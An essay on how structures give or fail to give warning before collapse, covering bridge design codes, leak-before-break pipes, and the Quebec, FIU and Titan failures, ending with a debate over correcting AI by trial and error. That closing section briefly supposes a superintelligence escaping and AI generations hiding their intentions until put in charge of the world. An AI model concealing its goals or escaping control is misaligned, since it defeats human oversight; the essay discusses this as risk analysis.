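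Repairs can also go unreported for professional reasons. An owner has little to gain by announcing that a bridge was weaker than people thought, so the designers of the next bridge may never hear of the weakness. The Millennium Bridge's designers did not know about earlier cases of swaying because of the same gap in reporting.

Hindsight creates a different problem because it can make earlier observations look like clear warnings. Read with its collapse in mind, the Carola Bridge's record looks like four decades of them. Engineers noticed in 1983 that the main span was sagging at one of its joints, and by early 1993 the average sag had reached an estimated 30 centimetres. In 2000 inspectors recorded fine cracks running across the deck. They also knew of some cracks parallel to the wires, but nobody followed these up. At other bridges, such cracks have since turned out to accompany serious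 damage to the steel.

At the time, creep, the slow deformation of concrete under constant load, was a reasonable explanation for most of it. The sag in 1993 was about 80 per cent of what engineers expected over the bridge's 80-year life, but creep is fastest in the early years. Measurements at the joints also changed more and more slowly, as they should if creep is the cause. Scheerer and colleagues call the explanation plausible, even though the engineers never considered that wires might have broken unnoticed. From 2004 engineers also measured the gap at the sagging joint, but these readings were unsuitable for detecting an approaching failure.

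Engineers had another reason to feel safe. Specialists had known since the 1990s that this steel could crack, but a 1996 calculation indicated that visible cracks would appear before the bridge failed. Inspectors therefore expected larger cracks if the bridge was in danger, and took the small ones as a sign that it was safe. The calculation had left out the support from the neighbouring deck. A false belief that a structure will give warning can be more dangerous than no belief, because people then treat the absence of warning as evidence of safety.

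We can't judge whether the sag and cracks were warnings without knowing how often sound bridges have them too. Suppose that 10 bridges in 1,000 are going to fail, and that nine of those 10 have fine cracks, as do a fifth of the sound ones. Investigators would later find that 90 per cent of the failed bridges had cracks. But an inspector checking all 1,000 beforehand would find 207 with cracks, of which only nine, or about 4 per cent, are going to fail. The cracks would therefore be a far less clear sign before the failures than they seemed afterwards, though closing all 207 bridges might still be right if the closures were short and a collapse would kill many people.

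Dresden's public prosecutors closed their investigation into the collapse in July 2026 (Leipziger Zeitung, *Einsturz der Carolabrücke in Dresden*, 2026). The inspections prompted by the collapse may eventually produce better figures. BAM estimated that thousands of structures contain at-risk steel. If their owners published every result, including those that found no damage, engineers could compare each bridge's visible condition with the state of its wires. That would give a rate for one kind of damage in one country. Großenhain and Landstuhl, one with cracked wires and one without, are far too few for an estimate.

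## Designing structures so that they warn before they fail

Engineers can often decide in advance whether a structure will give warning before it fails. For example, the amount of steel in a concrete beam largely determines whether an overloaded beam sags and cracks or breaks suddenly. *Target Reliability*, a chapter of the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) model code, gives the general rule that a part likely to collapse without warning needs more reliability than one whose collapse gives people time to act. Designers therefore either design the part to give warning or make it stronger.

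### Steel that yields before concrete crushes

When a beam bends under a load, its top shortens and its underside stretches. Concrete is weak when pulled, so builders put steel bars near the underside. If an overload makes the steel yield first, the bars stretch a long way without losing strength. Cracks open along the underside and the beam sags visibly, and in a building, doors may jam. The concrete at the top crushes only later. If the concrete crushes before the steel yields, the beam fails with little visible warning.

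Adding steel makes a beam stronger but also brings it closer to sudden failure. Bartlett, in *Risk-Based Evaluation of Existing Highway Bridges*, measures the amount of steel by

ω = Af₍y₎/(bdf₍c₎)

where A is the area of the bars, f₍y₎ the stress at which they yield, b the width of the beam, d the depth from its top to the bars and f₍c₎ the crushing strength of the concrete. Concrete crushes when it has shortened by about 0.3 per cent. At that moment the top c of the beam's depth is in compression, and by simple geometry the steel has stretched by

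0.3 per cent × (d − c)/c

For concrete of ordinary strength c is about 1.4ωd, as long as the steel has yielded. Common reinforcing steel yields at a stretch of about 0.2 per cent, which gives the following results:

| ω | Stretch of the steel when the concrete crushes | Multiple of the stretch at yield | Strength factor in ACI 318 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.0% | 20 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.78% | 3.9 | 0.90 |
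| 0.30 | 0.42% | 2.1 | 0.84 |
| 0.60 | 0.16% | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The beam in the second row has four times as much steel as the one in the first and is about 3.6 times as strong, but its bars stretch only a fifth as far before it fails. The bars in the last row never yield.

The factors in the last column come from ACI 318, the main American code for concrete buildings. Designers multiply the calculated strength of a member by its factor before comparing it with the load. A member with a factor of 0.90 needs a calculated strength of 1,000 kilonewtons to carry a design load of 900, and one with a factor of 0.65 needs 1,385. The lack of warning accounts for only part of this difference. Members in which the concrete crushes first are also more sensitive to poor concrete, and many are columns that hold up large areas of floor. The current code doesn't allow ordinary beams to be designed so that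 they fall in the last two rows.

Too little steel is also dangerous. When the concrete first cracks, the bars must take over the tension it was carrying, and if there are too few of them, they snap immediately. Codes therefore set a minimum amount of steel as well as a maximum.

Even a well-designed beam has little spare strength left when it warns of failure by moving. Bartlett calculates that if ω is below 0.3, the bending force at failure is typically only 1 to 5 per cent greater than when the steel yields. That margin is enough if people can stop the load from rising, as they can with traffic, but it may not be enough if snow keeps falling.

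The pattern of the load also affects how much a beam sags. By Bartlett's formulas, if a beam fails at 3 per cent above yield, the steel yields along only 3 per cent of the beam's length under a single weight in the middle, 17 per cent under an evenly spread load, and 35 per cent under two equal weights at the third points. The same beam can therefore give much more warning under one load than under another.

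### A number for warning

Codes express the required margin as a reliability index, β. Ghosn, Frangopol and colleagues, in *Reliability-Based Performance Indicators for Structural Members*, relate it to the probability of failure by

P = Φ(−β)

where Φ(−β) is the share of a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, that lies more than β standard deviations below the average. A β of 2.5 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 160, and a β of 4 to about 1 in 32,000.

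The target reliability index behind ACI 318 is 2.5 for slabs, 3.5 for beams and 4.0 for ordinary columns. In American steel design, it is 3.0 for members and 4.5 for connections. Ghosn and colleagues attribute the higher targets for connections, fracture and buckling to their brittle failure, though the low cost of strengthening connections may also be a reason. One exception to the pattern is the American aluminium standard, which has the same target for buckling as for yielding.

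Canada's bridge code deals with warning more explicitly. It uses a criterion by D. E. Allen, a Canadian engineer, for the acceptable probability of failure:

P = KA/(W√n)

Here n is the number of people at risk and W is the warning factor, which is close to 1 for sudden failure and much smaller for failure that people can see coming. A reflects the kind of activity, since people accept more risk in some than in others, and K is a constant engineers set from experience. Because of the square root, putting a hundred times as many people at risk cuts the acceptable probability to a tenth.

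With the other quantities equal, Bartlett gives a target β of 3.5 for a sudden failure (W = 0.9) and 2.86 for a gradual one (W = 0.1). These correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 4,300 and 1 in 470. The gradual failure is allowed to be nine times as likely because its W is one-ninth as large. W is, in effect, a rough measure of how likely a failure is to catch people by surprise.

In practice, an engineer assessing an existing bridge looks the target up instead of estimating W. Mufti, Bakht and colleagues (2018), in *A Case for Adding an Inspection Level Related to SHM*, reproduce the Canadian code's targets for normal traffic. With routine inspection they are:

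| How the part fails | Its failure brings down the bridge | The bridge survives its failure | The damage stays local |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | 3.75 | 3.50 | 3.25 |
| Suddenly, but it keeps some strength | 3.50 | 3.25 | 3.00 |
| Gradually | 3.25 | 3.00 | 2.75 |

If nobody can inspect the part, every target rises by 0.25. If the engineer making the assessment inspects it in person, the target falls by 0.25, except for parts that fail suddenly and keep no strength afterwards. The exception makes sense because even a careful inspection may find nothing wrong with a column that is about to buckle. The targets range from 2.50 to 4.00.

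Bartlett works through a concrete arch bridge in Oregon with illustrative loads. The top chord of the arch is brittle and the bridge depends on it, so the chord's target is 3.75. A floor beam bends gradually and has neighbours to share its load, so its target is 3.00. A higher target means higher safety factors on the loads. The chord must be able to carry 1,695 units but can carry only 1,550, so it fails the check. The beam must carry 153 and can carry 155, so it passes. Swapping their safety factors would reverse both results, because the chord would then need to carry only 1,532 and the beam 170. The results therefore depend on how much warning engineers expect and how far a failure would spread.

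This saves money, because heavier modern trucks mostly affect floor beams and similar short parts, which tend to be ductile and easy to inspect. But a bridge may then be weaker because engineers expect a warning, which puts people in more danger if the warning doesn't come or nobody acts on it.

The table also gives credit for spare load paths, but Bartlett argues that they are an inconsistent indicator of warning. He would rather calculate how far a part sags just before it fails. On his scale, W falls as that sag grows from 1/240 of the span to 1/20, or from 5 centimetres to 60 for a beam 12 metres long. The Carola Bridge supports his doubt about spare load paths, because the neighbouring deck helped support its tram deck and so kept the cracks small.

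Engineers can also put a part in the wrong row. Mufti and colleagues describe a load test on a compressed chord in a steel truss bridge. Engineers expect this type of chord to buckle suddenly and bring down the truss, but it failed locally and went on carrying load. Mufti and colleagues also report that of 82 suspect bridges tested under very heavy trucks, 62 could have their weight limits raised or removed. One bridge with a 6-tonne limit carried a truck of about 100 tonnes. These errors were on the safe side, but engineers made them with common types of bridge that they had analysed for decades. Mufti and colleagues want the code to allow lower targets for bridges fitted with sensors and tested in this way.

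Extra safety margin doesn't give a warning to a structure that fails without one. The steel bars of the Silver Bridge would belong in the most demanding category of the Canadian table, because the bridge depended on each of them, they broke suddenly, and nobody could inspect the joints. Thicker bars that cut the stress by a fifth would have let the crack grow about 56 per cent deeper before the steel broke, so the bridge would probably have lasted longer but fallen just as suddenly.

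### Pipes that leak before they break

Some rules require engineers to prove that a visible warning will come before failure, including one for the pipes that carry hot, high-pressure water in nuclear power stations. American regulators used to require designers to assume that a large pipe could break in two without notice and whip about, so power stations needed massive steel restraints around their pipes. The restraints were expensive and got in the way of inspectors. Since the 1980s, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has let operators leave them out if an analysis shows that the pipe would leak long before it broke.

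Engineers first rule out causes of damage that could produce unusual cracks, such as corrosion and water hammer (a sudden surge of pressure). They then imagine a crack all the way through the wall, long enough to leak ten times as fast as the slowest leak that the station's instruments can reliably detect (ten gallons per minute if they can detect one). The engineers must show that only a crack at least twice as long would break the pipe, even in a severe earthquake. The imagined crack must also remain stable under loads about 1.4 times as large as expected.

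By a simple estimate, these margins mean that operators should detect a leak when the crack is less than a sixth of its critical length. In an elastic plate under constant stress, a crack's width grows in proportion to its length, so the area of the opening, and roughly the leak, grows with the square of the length. A crack that leaks at ten times the detectable rate is therefore about 3.2 times as long as the shortest detectable one, and the critical crack is at least twice as long as that. Real leaks are harder to predict because the water passes through a rough, narrow gap and partly turns to steam, which is one reason for the tenfold margin.

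Instruments monitor for leaks while the reactor is running, and the operating licence requires operators to shut it down within hours if a leak exceeds its limit and they cannot fix it. Operators are therefore likely to have enough time to respond, and they don't have to debate whether the leak is serious.

Whether a pipe leaks before it breaks depends on the shape of the crack. A crack through the wall along 5 per cent of the circumference leaks while 95 per cent of the steel is still in place, but a crack halfway through the wall around the entire circumference leaves only half the steel intact and doesn't leak at all. Corrosion can also thin a wall over a wide area until it bursts. In 1986, a pipe carrying water towards the steam generators at the Surry power station in Virginia burst this way, and four workers died. No one had approved that pipe under the leak-before-break rule, but the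 accident shows why the rule excludes pipes prone to such thinning.

Engineers can also be wrong about which kinds of damage are possible. In 2000 workers at the V. C. Summer station in South Carolina traced deposits from leaking coolant to a crack in a weld of a main reactor pipe. The pipe did leak first, but the crack came from stress corrosion, which the analysis behind approvals for such pipes had assumed would not occur. The NRC never relied completely on pipes leaking before they break, and it still requires power stations to have emergency cooling that can cope with the sudden break of the largest pipe.

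### Bridges that crack before they fall

German engineers apply a similar check to older prestressed bridges whose steel wires are prone to stress corrosion. They must show that if the wires break one after another, the concrete will crack visibly while enough wires remain to carry the full load.

A crack opens when the bridge's load has overcome both the squeeze from the wires and the concrete's own resistance to pulling. Let s be the pulling stress that the bridge's weight and everyday traffic would cause at the surface without the wires, p the squeeze from a full set of wires, and f the tensile strength of the concrete. If r is the fraction of the wires still intact when the first crack appears, then

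s − rp = f

and so

r = (s − f)/p

Suppose s is 10 newtons per square millimetre, p is 12 and f is 3. The first crack then appears when 58 per cent of the wires are left. If the intact section could carry twice the full load, and its strength falls in proportion to the number of wires, it can still carry 1.17 times the full load at that point, so it passes the check.

Suppose the concrete is better and f is 5. The first crack doesn't appear until only 42 per cent of the wires are left. The section can then carry only 0.83 times the full load, so a heavy day's traffic could break it before anyone had seen a crack. Stronger concrete is a disadvantage in this check because more steel is lost before a crack appears. An engineer who assumes a low concrete strength to be cautious therefore makes the result less safe.

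Lighter everyday traffic has the same effect, and so does a position along the bridge where the bending is small. With s at 8 and f at 3, r is again 42 per cent. Engineers therefore have to repeat the check at many cross-sections, because a bridge that passes it in the middle of a span may fail it nearer the piers. Ordinary steel bars in the concrete help because they can keep carrying load after the wires break. The European code for concrete bridges lets designers of new prestressed bridges guard against sudden failure by including enough of these bars to take over the load when the concrete cracks.

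A pass guarantees that the crack comes before the collapse, but not how many years before, and German bridges normally have a main inspection only every six years. The crack may also be hidden. Over a pier, the top of the deck is in tension, so the crack forms there, and on a road bridge asphalt usually covers it. The calculation must also include every way the bridge can carry its load, and the 1996 calculation for the Carola Bridge didn't.

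### Mechanisms that nobody has included

All these methods require engineers to know how the structure might fail. Engineers can make steel yield before concrete crushes because they know an overloaded beam fails in one of those two ways. JCSS states that its reliability targets don't cover failures caused by human error or ignorance. JCSS relies on quality assurance to prevent gross errors, but checking a calculation against the accepted rules won't reveal a mechanism that the rules leave out.

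Ghosn and colleagues explain that code writers usually set the target β for new structures at the average β of a set of existing structures that have performed well. In their worked example, new data on the strength of materials lower that average from 3.52 to 2.33, which raises the nominal probability of failure from about 1 in 4,600 to 1 in 100. Yet the safety factors that designers use hardly change, because the code writers lower the target to match. Because the method relies on past performance, it is robust when new structures resemble the old ones but can't reveal a danger that the old ones never faced. Ghosn and colleagues warn against reading β as a real failure rate.

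Tacoma Narrows and the Millennium Bridge differed from most earlier bridges in the ways that mattered. At Tacoma, more strength against the steady push of the wind would have done little to stop the deck from twisting. Ductile steel wouldn't have helped either, because it gives warning of too much load, and the problem was too little damping. In London, the standard loads for pedestrians left out the force that made the deck sway. Tests built into AI development have the same limitation if nobody knows which failure to test for.

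Some of the knowledge the designers lacked was already available in the record of nineteenth-century wind failures and in the Auckland film. But neither had become a design rule, so the designers didn't have to meet a requirement or do a calculation that could have shown their design to be inadequate.

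## Warnings that were seen but not acted on in time

A structure designed to crack or sag before it fails protects people only if somebody responds to those signs. *Listening to the Structure* (2022), a paper on forensic engineering, lists collapses that came some time after clear signs of failure, including the Quebec Bridge in 1907, the roof of the Hartford Civic Center in 1978, an overpass at Laval in Quebec in 2006 and a footbridge at Florida International University (FIU) in 2018. The paper suggests that people may not recognise a sign, or may not know whom to tell, who should decide or how to warn the public.

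Like other records of collapses, this list leaves out the structures that a warning saved. But official inquiries have recorded in detail who knew what, and when, before the Quebec and FIU bridge collapses and the 2023 implosion of the submersible Titan.

### The Quebec Bridge, 1907

The Quebec Bridge was to cross the St Lawrence River with a clear span of 1,800 feet, the longest cantilever anyone had attempted, according to *Collapse of the Quebec Bridge, 1907*. By August 1907 the southern half reached far out over the water with no support under its outer end. As workers added steel there, they increased the compression in the lower chords, the heavy members along the bottom of the bridge. Each chord consisted of four steel ribs, about four and a half feet deep, held in line by light diagonal bars called latticing. The Royal Commission's *Quebec Bridge Inquiry Report* (1908) found that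 the latticing was too weak. The designers had also underestimated the bridge's weight and never corrected the figure.

On 6 August Norman McLure, an inspector at the site, wrote to Theodore Cooper, the consulting engineer, who was in New York, to report that ribs at one joint were out of line. Cooper asked how they had bent. The Phoenix Bridge Company, which was building the bridge, thought its factory had probably bent them, while Cooper suspected that a beam had struck them during construction. McLure replied that he had inspected the ribs before workers put them up and would have noticed. The letters went back and forth for three weeks while the work continued.

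On the morning of 27 August an inspector noticed that a different chord, near the main pier, was plainly bent. One of its ribs was two and a quarter inches out of line, up from three-quarters of an inch when McLure had measured it a little over a week earlier.

This growth was more alarming than the size of the bend. In the simplest theory of a slightly crooked column, a bend that starts at e₀ grows under a thrust P to

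e = e₀/(1 − P/P₍c₎)

where P₍c₎ is the thrust at which the column buckles. Going from 85 to 95 per cent of P₍c₎ raises the thrust by only about 12 per cent but triples the bend. The formula describes a solid column, and at Quebec the latticing gave way first, so it can't tell us how close the chord was to failing. But a bend left over from the factory would not have tripled in a week unless the chord was near its limit.

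The men at the site disagreed about the bend in the chord. Phoenix's resident engineer maintained that it had always been there. He knew how carefully his superiors had made their calculations, and the stress was still below the maximum they had planned for. The foreman said he would stop adding steel, then changed his mind overnight and moved the crane forward. E. A. Hoare, the bridge company's chief engineer, had the power to stop him but let the work go on, and nobody measured the chord again. The men at the site estimated that the move added only 50 pounds per square inch to a chord already carrying about 18,000, and they feared that a stoppage would drive the workers away and end the season.

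They also avoided sending the details by telegraph or telephone, partly because the workmen were already anxious. They posted their measurements and sent McLure to New York. He saw Cooper shortly after 11 a.m. on 29 August. At 12.16 p.m. Cooper telegraphed Phoenix's office in Pennsylvania that no more load should go on the bridge. He did not telegraph Quebec, because McLure had told him that work there had stopped and because he expected Phoenix to act faster. Phoenix's chief engineer read the message at about three o'clock and arranged a meeting for when McLure arrived. The bridge fell at almost the same minute that those at the meeting decided to wait until morning. The collapse took no more than 15 seconds and killed 75 of the 86 men at work.

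The Royal Commission concluded that no action after 27 August could have saved the bridge, because bracing it or taking it down would have put too many workers in danger. Better judgement might still have saved the men, and the bridge might have stood some days longer without the extra load. On the last day, Phoenix's designer calculated that the rivets in the latticing were already at their maximum permitted stress. The commissioners could not understand why he and his colleagues disregarded this result.

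### The FIU footbridge, 2018

At Quebec, the one engineer whose judgement everyone trusted was hundreds of miles away, but the designer of the FIU bridge looked at its cracks in person less than six hours before it fell.

The bridge was a concrete truss over an eight-lane road in Miami. Its 174-foot main span was in place, but the rest was unfinished. The NTSB's *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019) traces the failure to the joint where the last main diagonal at the north end met the deck. FIGG, which designed the bridge, had underestimated the load on that joint and overestimated its strength, according to Insurance Journal (2019).

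Cracks appeared at least three weeks before the collapse. On 24 February, while workers were removing the supports on which they had cast the span, they heard a loud crack and found a fracture near the joint. On 10 March a contractor moved the span into place over the road, and workers then slackened two steel rods that had been squeezing the diagonal during the move. The cracks grew to more than 0.6 inches wide, over 40 times the limit of about 0.016 inches that engineers generally accept in reinforced concrete.

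The construction company emailed photographs to FIGG on the afternoon of 12 March and described some of the cracks as rather large and of concern. FIGG replied the next morning that the cracks were not a safety issue, and that evening it recommended tightening the rods again. The cracks had been smaller before the workers slackened the rods, so FIGG's engineers reasoned that they should undo that change.

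But tightening the rods increased the diagonal's force on a joint that was now badly damaged, and it could not mend the concrete. The damage had made the process irreversible, much as a system that has jumped to a large motion may not return to a small one when the load drops slightly.

At about 8 a.m. on 15 March, FIGG's chief engineer for the bridge inspected the cracks. He then gave a presentation to the university, the state transport department, the construction company and the firm hired to inspect the work. According to the inspection firm's minutes, he said the cracks looked more significant than in the photographs, but FIGG's own minutes omit this. He still advised that there was no safety concern. ENR's *Spreading cracks on FIU bridge failed to alarm project team* (2019) reports that the inspection firm asked whether the span needed temporary supports. According to the Miami Herald,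 everyone at the meeting knew that the cracks were getting worse, but FIGG did not ask the state to close the road during the work.

FIGG had told the workers to tighten the rods in small steps and stop if the cracks grew. An inspector on the deck watched the cracks and saw no growth. The span fell at 1.46 p.m., immediately after the workers had finished tightening, killing one worker and five people in vehicles. The inspection firm's specialist in this kind of work might have noticed something else, but he was absent because the firm had learned of the plan only that morning.

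The chairman of the NTSB said afterwards that the cracks should have led the university and its contractors to close the road under the bridge. Closing it would have required much less certainty than a repair, which can't be done safely without knowing why the joint is cracking.

### The Titan submersible, 2022–2023

OceanGate, an American company, took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, about 3,800 metres down, in a submersible called Titan. Its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder five inches thick, made of five layers glued together and closed at the ends with titanium domes. The company had already scrapped an earlier cylinder because it was damaged. It never established how many dives the new cylinder could survive and relied partly on instruments to show when to retire it.

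The hull of OceanGate's submersible carried acoustic sensors, which counted the noises of cracking fibres, and strain gauges, which measured how much the wall deformed. Thirty noises in a dive triggered a yellow warning, and at fifty the pilot was supposed to abort. The count restarted from zero on every dive and left out noises at the surface. OceanGate had set these limits from tests on earlier hulls and assumed that a worn hull would gradually become noisier. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* found that the company had never tested whether the alarm would come early enough for the submersible to reach the surface.

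On 15 July 2022, at the end of the submersible Titan's 80th logged dive, people inside it and on a nearby boat heard a loud bang. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) concludes that layers of the hull had probably separated after it surfaced. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's report, quoted in *Coast Guard investigation reveals OceanGate Titan tragedy was entirely preventable*, OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, decided that the submersible had merely shifted in its frame and ordered no further investigation. After looking at the sensor data, he told his director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens."

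The data contained a second sign, but the company's graphs made it hard to see. Water pressure rises in proportion to depth, so the strain in a sound hull should too, and a graph of strain against depth should be a straight line. OceanGate instead plotted strain and depth side by side against time. When the NTSB plotted strain against depth, the line was straight for every dive up to and including dive 80, but curved in the first 500 metres of the next three dives. Anyone who had drawn that graph in July 2022 could have seen that the hull was responding differently to the same pressure.

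Two of those three dives reached the Titanic. The Titan then spent part of the winter uncovered in a car park in Newfoundland. In 2023 it made only shallow dives until 18 June, when it imploded on the way down to the wreck, killing Rush and the four others aboard. The acoustic alarm did not work as intended on that dive.

Investigators differ slightly on how the hull deteriorated. The NTSB thinks further damage of unknown origin occurred after dive 82, while the Canadian board thinks damage probably built up on every dive. Either way, the company had 11 months to stop diving. The NTSB thinks the company should have retired the hull immediately after dive 80.

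Rush had a history of rejecting criticism. In January 2018 his director of marine operations gave him a report describing visible defects in the first hull, and OceanGate fired the director within days. But Rush piloted the last dive himself, so indifference to other people's safety cannot be the whole explanation. He seems to have believed the hull was sound.

### Why surviving makes people less careful

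Surviving a worrying episode is some evidence that a structure is strong, but usually much less than it seems, and people tend to take it as proof.

Suppose that after the bang an engineer thought the hull was equally likely to be sound or damaged, and that a damaged hull had a one in ten chance of failing on each dive. Three safe dives would lower the probability of damage only from 50 to 42 per cent, because a damaged hull would survive three dives 73 per cent of the time. After ten safe dives, the probability would still be 26 per cent. If each dive also adds damage, past safe dives are even weaker evidence that the next will be safe, because each one leaves the hull weaker.

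Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley tested reactions to such episodes in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008). In one experiment, participants judged the manager of an uncrewed space mission who had skipped some checks. They all read about the same decisions, but the mission either succeeded, failed because of a design flaw, or survived the flaw by luck. Participants rated the manager about as highly when the mission survived by luck as when it succeeded, and higher than when it failed.

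In another experiment, participants controlled a rover on Mars and chose whether to drive through a dust storm or wait. Those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive. They were given the same odds of damage as everyone else but worried less about them, so giving people a more accurate probability may not be enough to make them cautious. The experiments used imaginary missions, though, and the participants were in no danger themselves.

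In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how a whole organisation can come to think this way. Hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before Challenger was lost in 1986. As shuttles kept returning safely, NASA and its contractor came to regard such damage as an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

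Something similar probably happened at Quebec. Inspectors had often recorded slightly wavy ribs, and most were harmless, so another crooked rib seemed unremarkable. On the Titan, Rush heard a noise like the slap of a ruler on a table during a dive in 2021, and the hull then made several more trips to the wreck. The FIU case fits less well, because the engineers there trusted a wrong calculation rather than growing used to the cracks over years, and the other firms trusted the engineers.

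### A fault that engineers repaired in time

The Citicorp Center in New York, a 59-storey tower completed in 1977, is the best-known case of engineers acting before anything visible had gone wrong. It stands on tall columns at the middle of each side instead of at the corners. *The Fifty-Nine-Story Crisis* (1995), by the journalist Joe Morgenstern, describes how the tower's structural engineer, William LeMessurier, rechecked the design in 1978 after a student's question.

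LeMessurier calculated that wind striking the tower diagonally would increase the force in some of its braces by 40 per cent. He had also learned that, to save money, the builders had bolted the joints in the braces instead of welding them. The force on some of these joints would increase by 160 per cent. The tower had a tuned mass damper to reduce its sway, but a storm could cut off the electricity it needed. LeMessurier estimated that without the damper, a storm of a strength expected once every 16 years could bring the tower down.

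He considered saying nothing, but within days he told the owner, which agreed to a repair. Welders worked at night from August to October, attaching two-inch-thick steel plates over more than 200 joints. Weather forecasters watched for storms, and the city prepared an evacuation plan. A hurricane approached in early September and then turned out to sea.

The warning was a number, so nobody could dismiss it as a bend from the factory or a shift in a frame. The engineer who found the fault also had the most authority to speak about it, and he went straight to people who could pay for the repair. At Quebec, by contrast, the inspector who was surest that the chord had bent had to persuade several engineers above him. Welders could also reach the joints from inside the offices, and people would have at least some hours' notice of a dangerous storm. If a 16-year storm were equally likely at any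 time of year, the chance of one during a three-month repair would be about 1.6 per cent, though it was presumably higher in hurricane season.

The owner and the engineers kept the danger from the public, and other designers could not learn from it until Morgenstern's article appeared 17 years later. More recent work at the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology suggests that diagonal winds were less severe for this tower than LeMessurier had calculated, so the repair may have been unnecessary. Repairing it was still the right decision given what he knew, and people who act on uncertain warnings will sometimes pay for repairs they did not need.

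### Lead time and response time compared

The table measures response times from a sign that people could have recognised at the time, and gives separate figures for protecting people and for saving the structure.

| Case and sign | Lead time | Time needed to protect people | Time needed to save the structure | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec, bend found on 27 August 1907 | 2 days | Under an hour, by clearing the bridge | Already too late | 75 |
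| Tacoma Narrows, twisting on 7 November 1940 | 1 hour | Minutes | At least 10 days | 0 |
| Citicorp, calculation in summer 1978 | Until the next severe storm | Hours, with a forecast | About 3 months | 0 |
| Millennium Bridge, sway on 10 June 2000 | Minutes for the crowd, no known limit for the bridge | Minutes | 20 months | 0 |
| FIU, photographs sent on 12 March 2018 | 3 days | Hours at most, by closing the road | Unknown | 6 |
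| Titan, bang on 15 July 2022 | 11 months | None, by cancelling the next dive | Needed a new hull | 5 |

In the three fatal cases, people had far more time than they needed to get out of danger, but they used it up deciding what to do. At Quebec, clearing the bridge would have taken less than an hour, yet the engineers were still discussing the bend more than two days after measuring it. They tried to settle the cause of the bend before stopping work, when they could have stopped work first.

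A limit agreed in advance can shorten the decision, as it does for a nuclear power station that must shut down when a leak exceeds a set rate. There were also limits at FIU, where the workers were to stop if the cracks grew, and on the Titan, whose pilot was to turn back after 50 noises. But nobody had tested whether either limit matched the way the structure would fail. At Quebec, a limit on the growth of a bend would have been enough, because McLure had already made the two measurements it required.

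## The argument over correcting AI by trial and error

People saw signs of danger at Quebec, in Miami and on the Titan early enough to act, but carried on. Optimists about AI expect developers to see similar signs and respond to them better.

### The premises

The argument for correcting AI by trial and error has four premises:

1. AI capabilities grow in steps, and people can learn something between one step and the next.
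2. Dangerous tendencies appear in weak systems before they appear in strong ones.
3. The failures of those weak systems are survivable.
4. Developers can find the cause of a failure and remove it before a much stronger system arrives.

If all four are true, developers can treat every system as a test of the next one. Critics mostly accept that people have survived AI's failures so far, but they doubt that the failures of weak systems show what strong ones will do, and that developers are removing the causes of those failures rather than the symptoms.

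### Iterative deployment and the turbojet

OpenAI used to think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can match people at all intellectual tasks, would arrive at a single moment. On that view, a developer could only practise for the moment, and should treat each earlier system more cautiously than its abilities seemed to require, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially held back its language model GPT-2. The company now regards AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It believes that real use of each system exposes faults and kinds of misuse that nobody predicted, and that society has time to adapt.

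An older version of the argument is that it is better to make mistakes early, because a mistake in a weak system does less damage than the same mistake in a strong one. In 2023 OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition lets people work out what they want from AI while the stakes are relatively low.

OpenAI considers findings from earlier models useful but not definitive, and it may limit a risky model to trusted users or release only the tools that the model builds. In July 2026 it argued that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so a new model should begin with limited, monitored use that the company can pause or reverse. This approach is easier to defend than a general release because only the failures that occur under limited use have to be survivable.

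Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected that this reasoning puts the burden of proof on the case against release. In his view, it inclines the company to release a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). The engineers at Quebec judged the bent chord by much the same standard.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a halt to the development of more capable AI, shares OpenAI's uncertainty but draws the opposite conclusion from it. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* argues that if superintelligence has a decent chance of causing human extinction, developers should wait until they know how to build it safely. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls the risks of superintelligence potentially catastrophic and suggests that empirical research could help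 the world decide whether the whole field should slow down. The two organizations disagree mainly about whether developers can get the evidence they need without first building something dangerous.

Fortune (2023) quotes Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that worrying about the safety of human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he discussed the fear that a superintelligence will escape as soon as somebody switches it on. He compared that scenario to building the first transatlantic jet and putting a thousand people in it without test flights, which no sensible engineer would do. He added that anybody can imagine hundreds of ways for an engine to blow up, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. He accepts that mistakes with AI may hurt some people, as mistakes with cars and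 aircraft have, but he doesn't think they will wipe out humanity.

The comparison shows that engineers can eventually solve safety problems they can't yet describe. But TIME added an editor's note that thousands of passengers died during aviation's trial and error. Each crash also left plenty of people alive to investigate it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI contrast the two industries on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They credit detailed crash investigations with keeping fatal accidents below one in 20 million flight hours, and say that AI companies instead retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour is rare, without establishing exactly what went wrong.

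LeCun proposed his own solution, an AI with built-in objectives that it could not violate. But he expected that kind of AI to come from a different design than language models, which developers have kept improving, so his reassurance may not apply to the systems they are building.

### Harms that climb in size

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works on AI safety at OpenAI, argues that smaller failures will come before larger ones. In *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), he rejects the idea of a sharp line between AI before and after superintelligence. He argues that AI systems overtake people in different skills at different times, and that people who use AI become more capable too.

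Barak imagines an AI that does an intern's work, then manages a team, then becomes mayor of a town and later governs a province. For there to be no warning, each generation of AI would have to hide its intentions perfectly, while still failing at other tasks, until somebody put one in charge of the world. Barak thinks this is possible but highly unlikely. He expects that on any path to extinction the harm from AI would grow roughly exponentially, as its capabilities do. People might explain each failure away, but then they would have "had many shots and missed them all".

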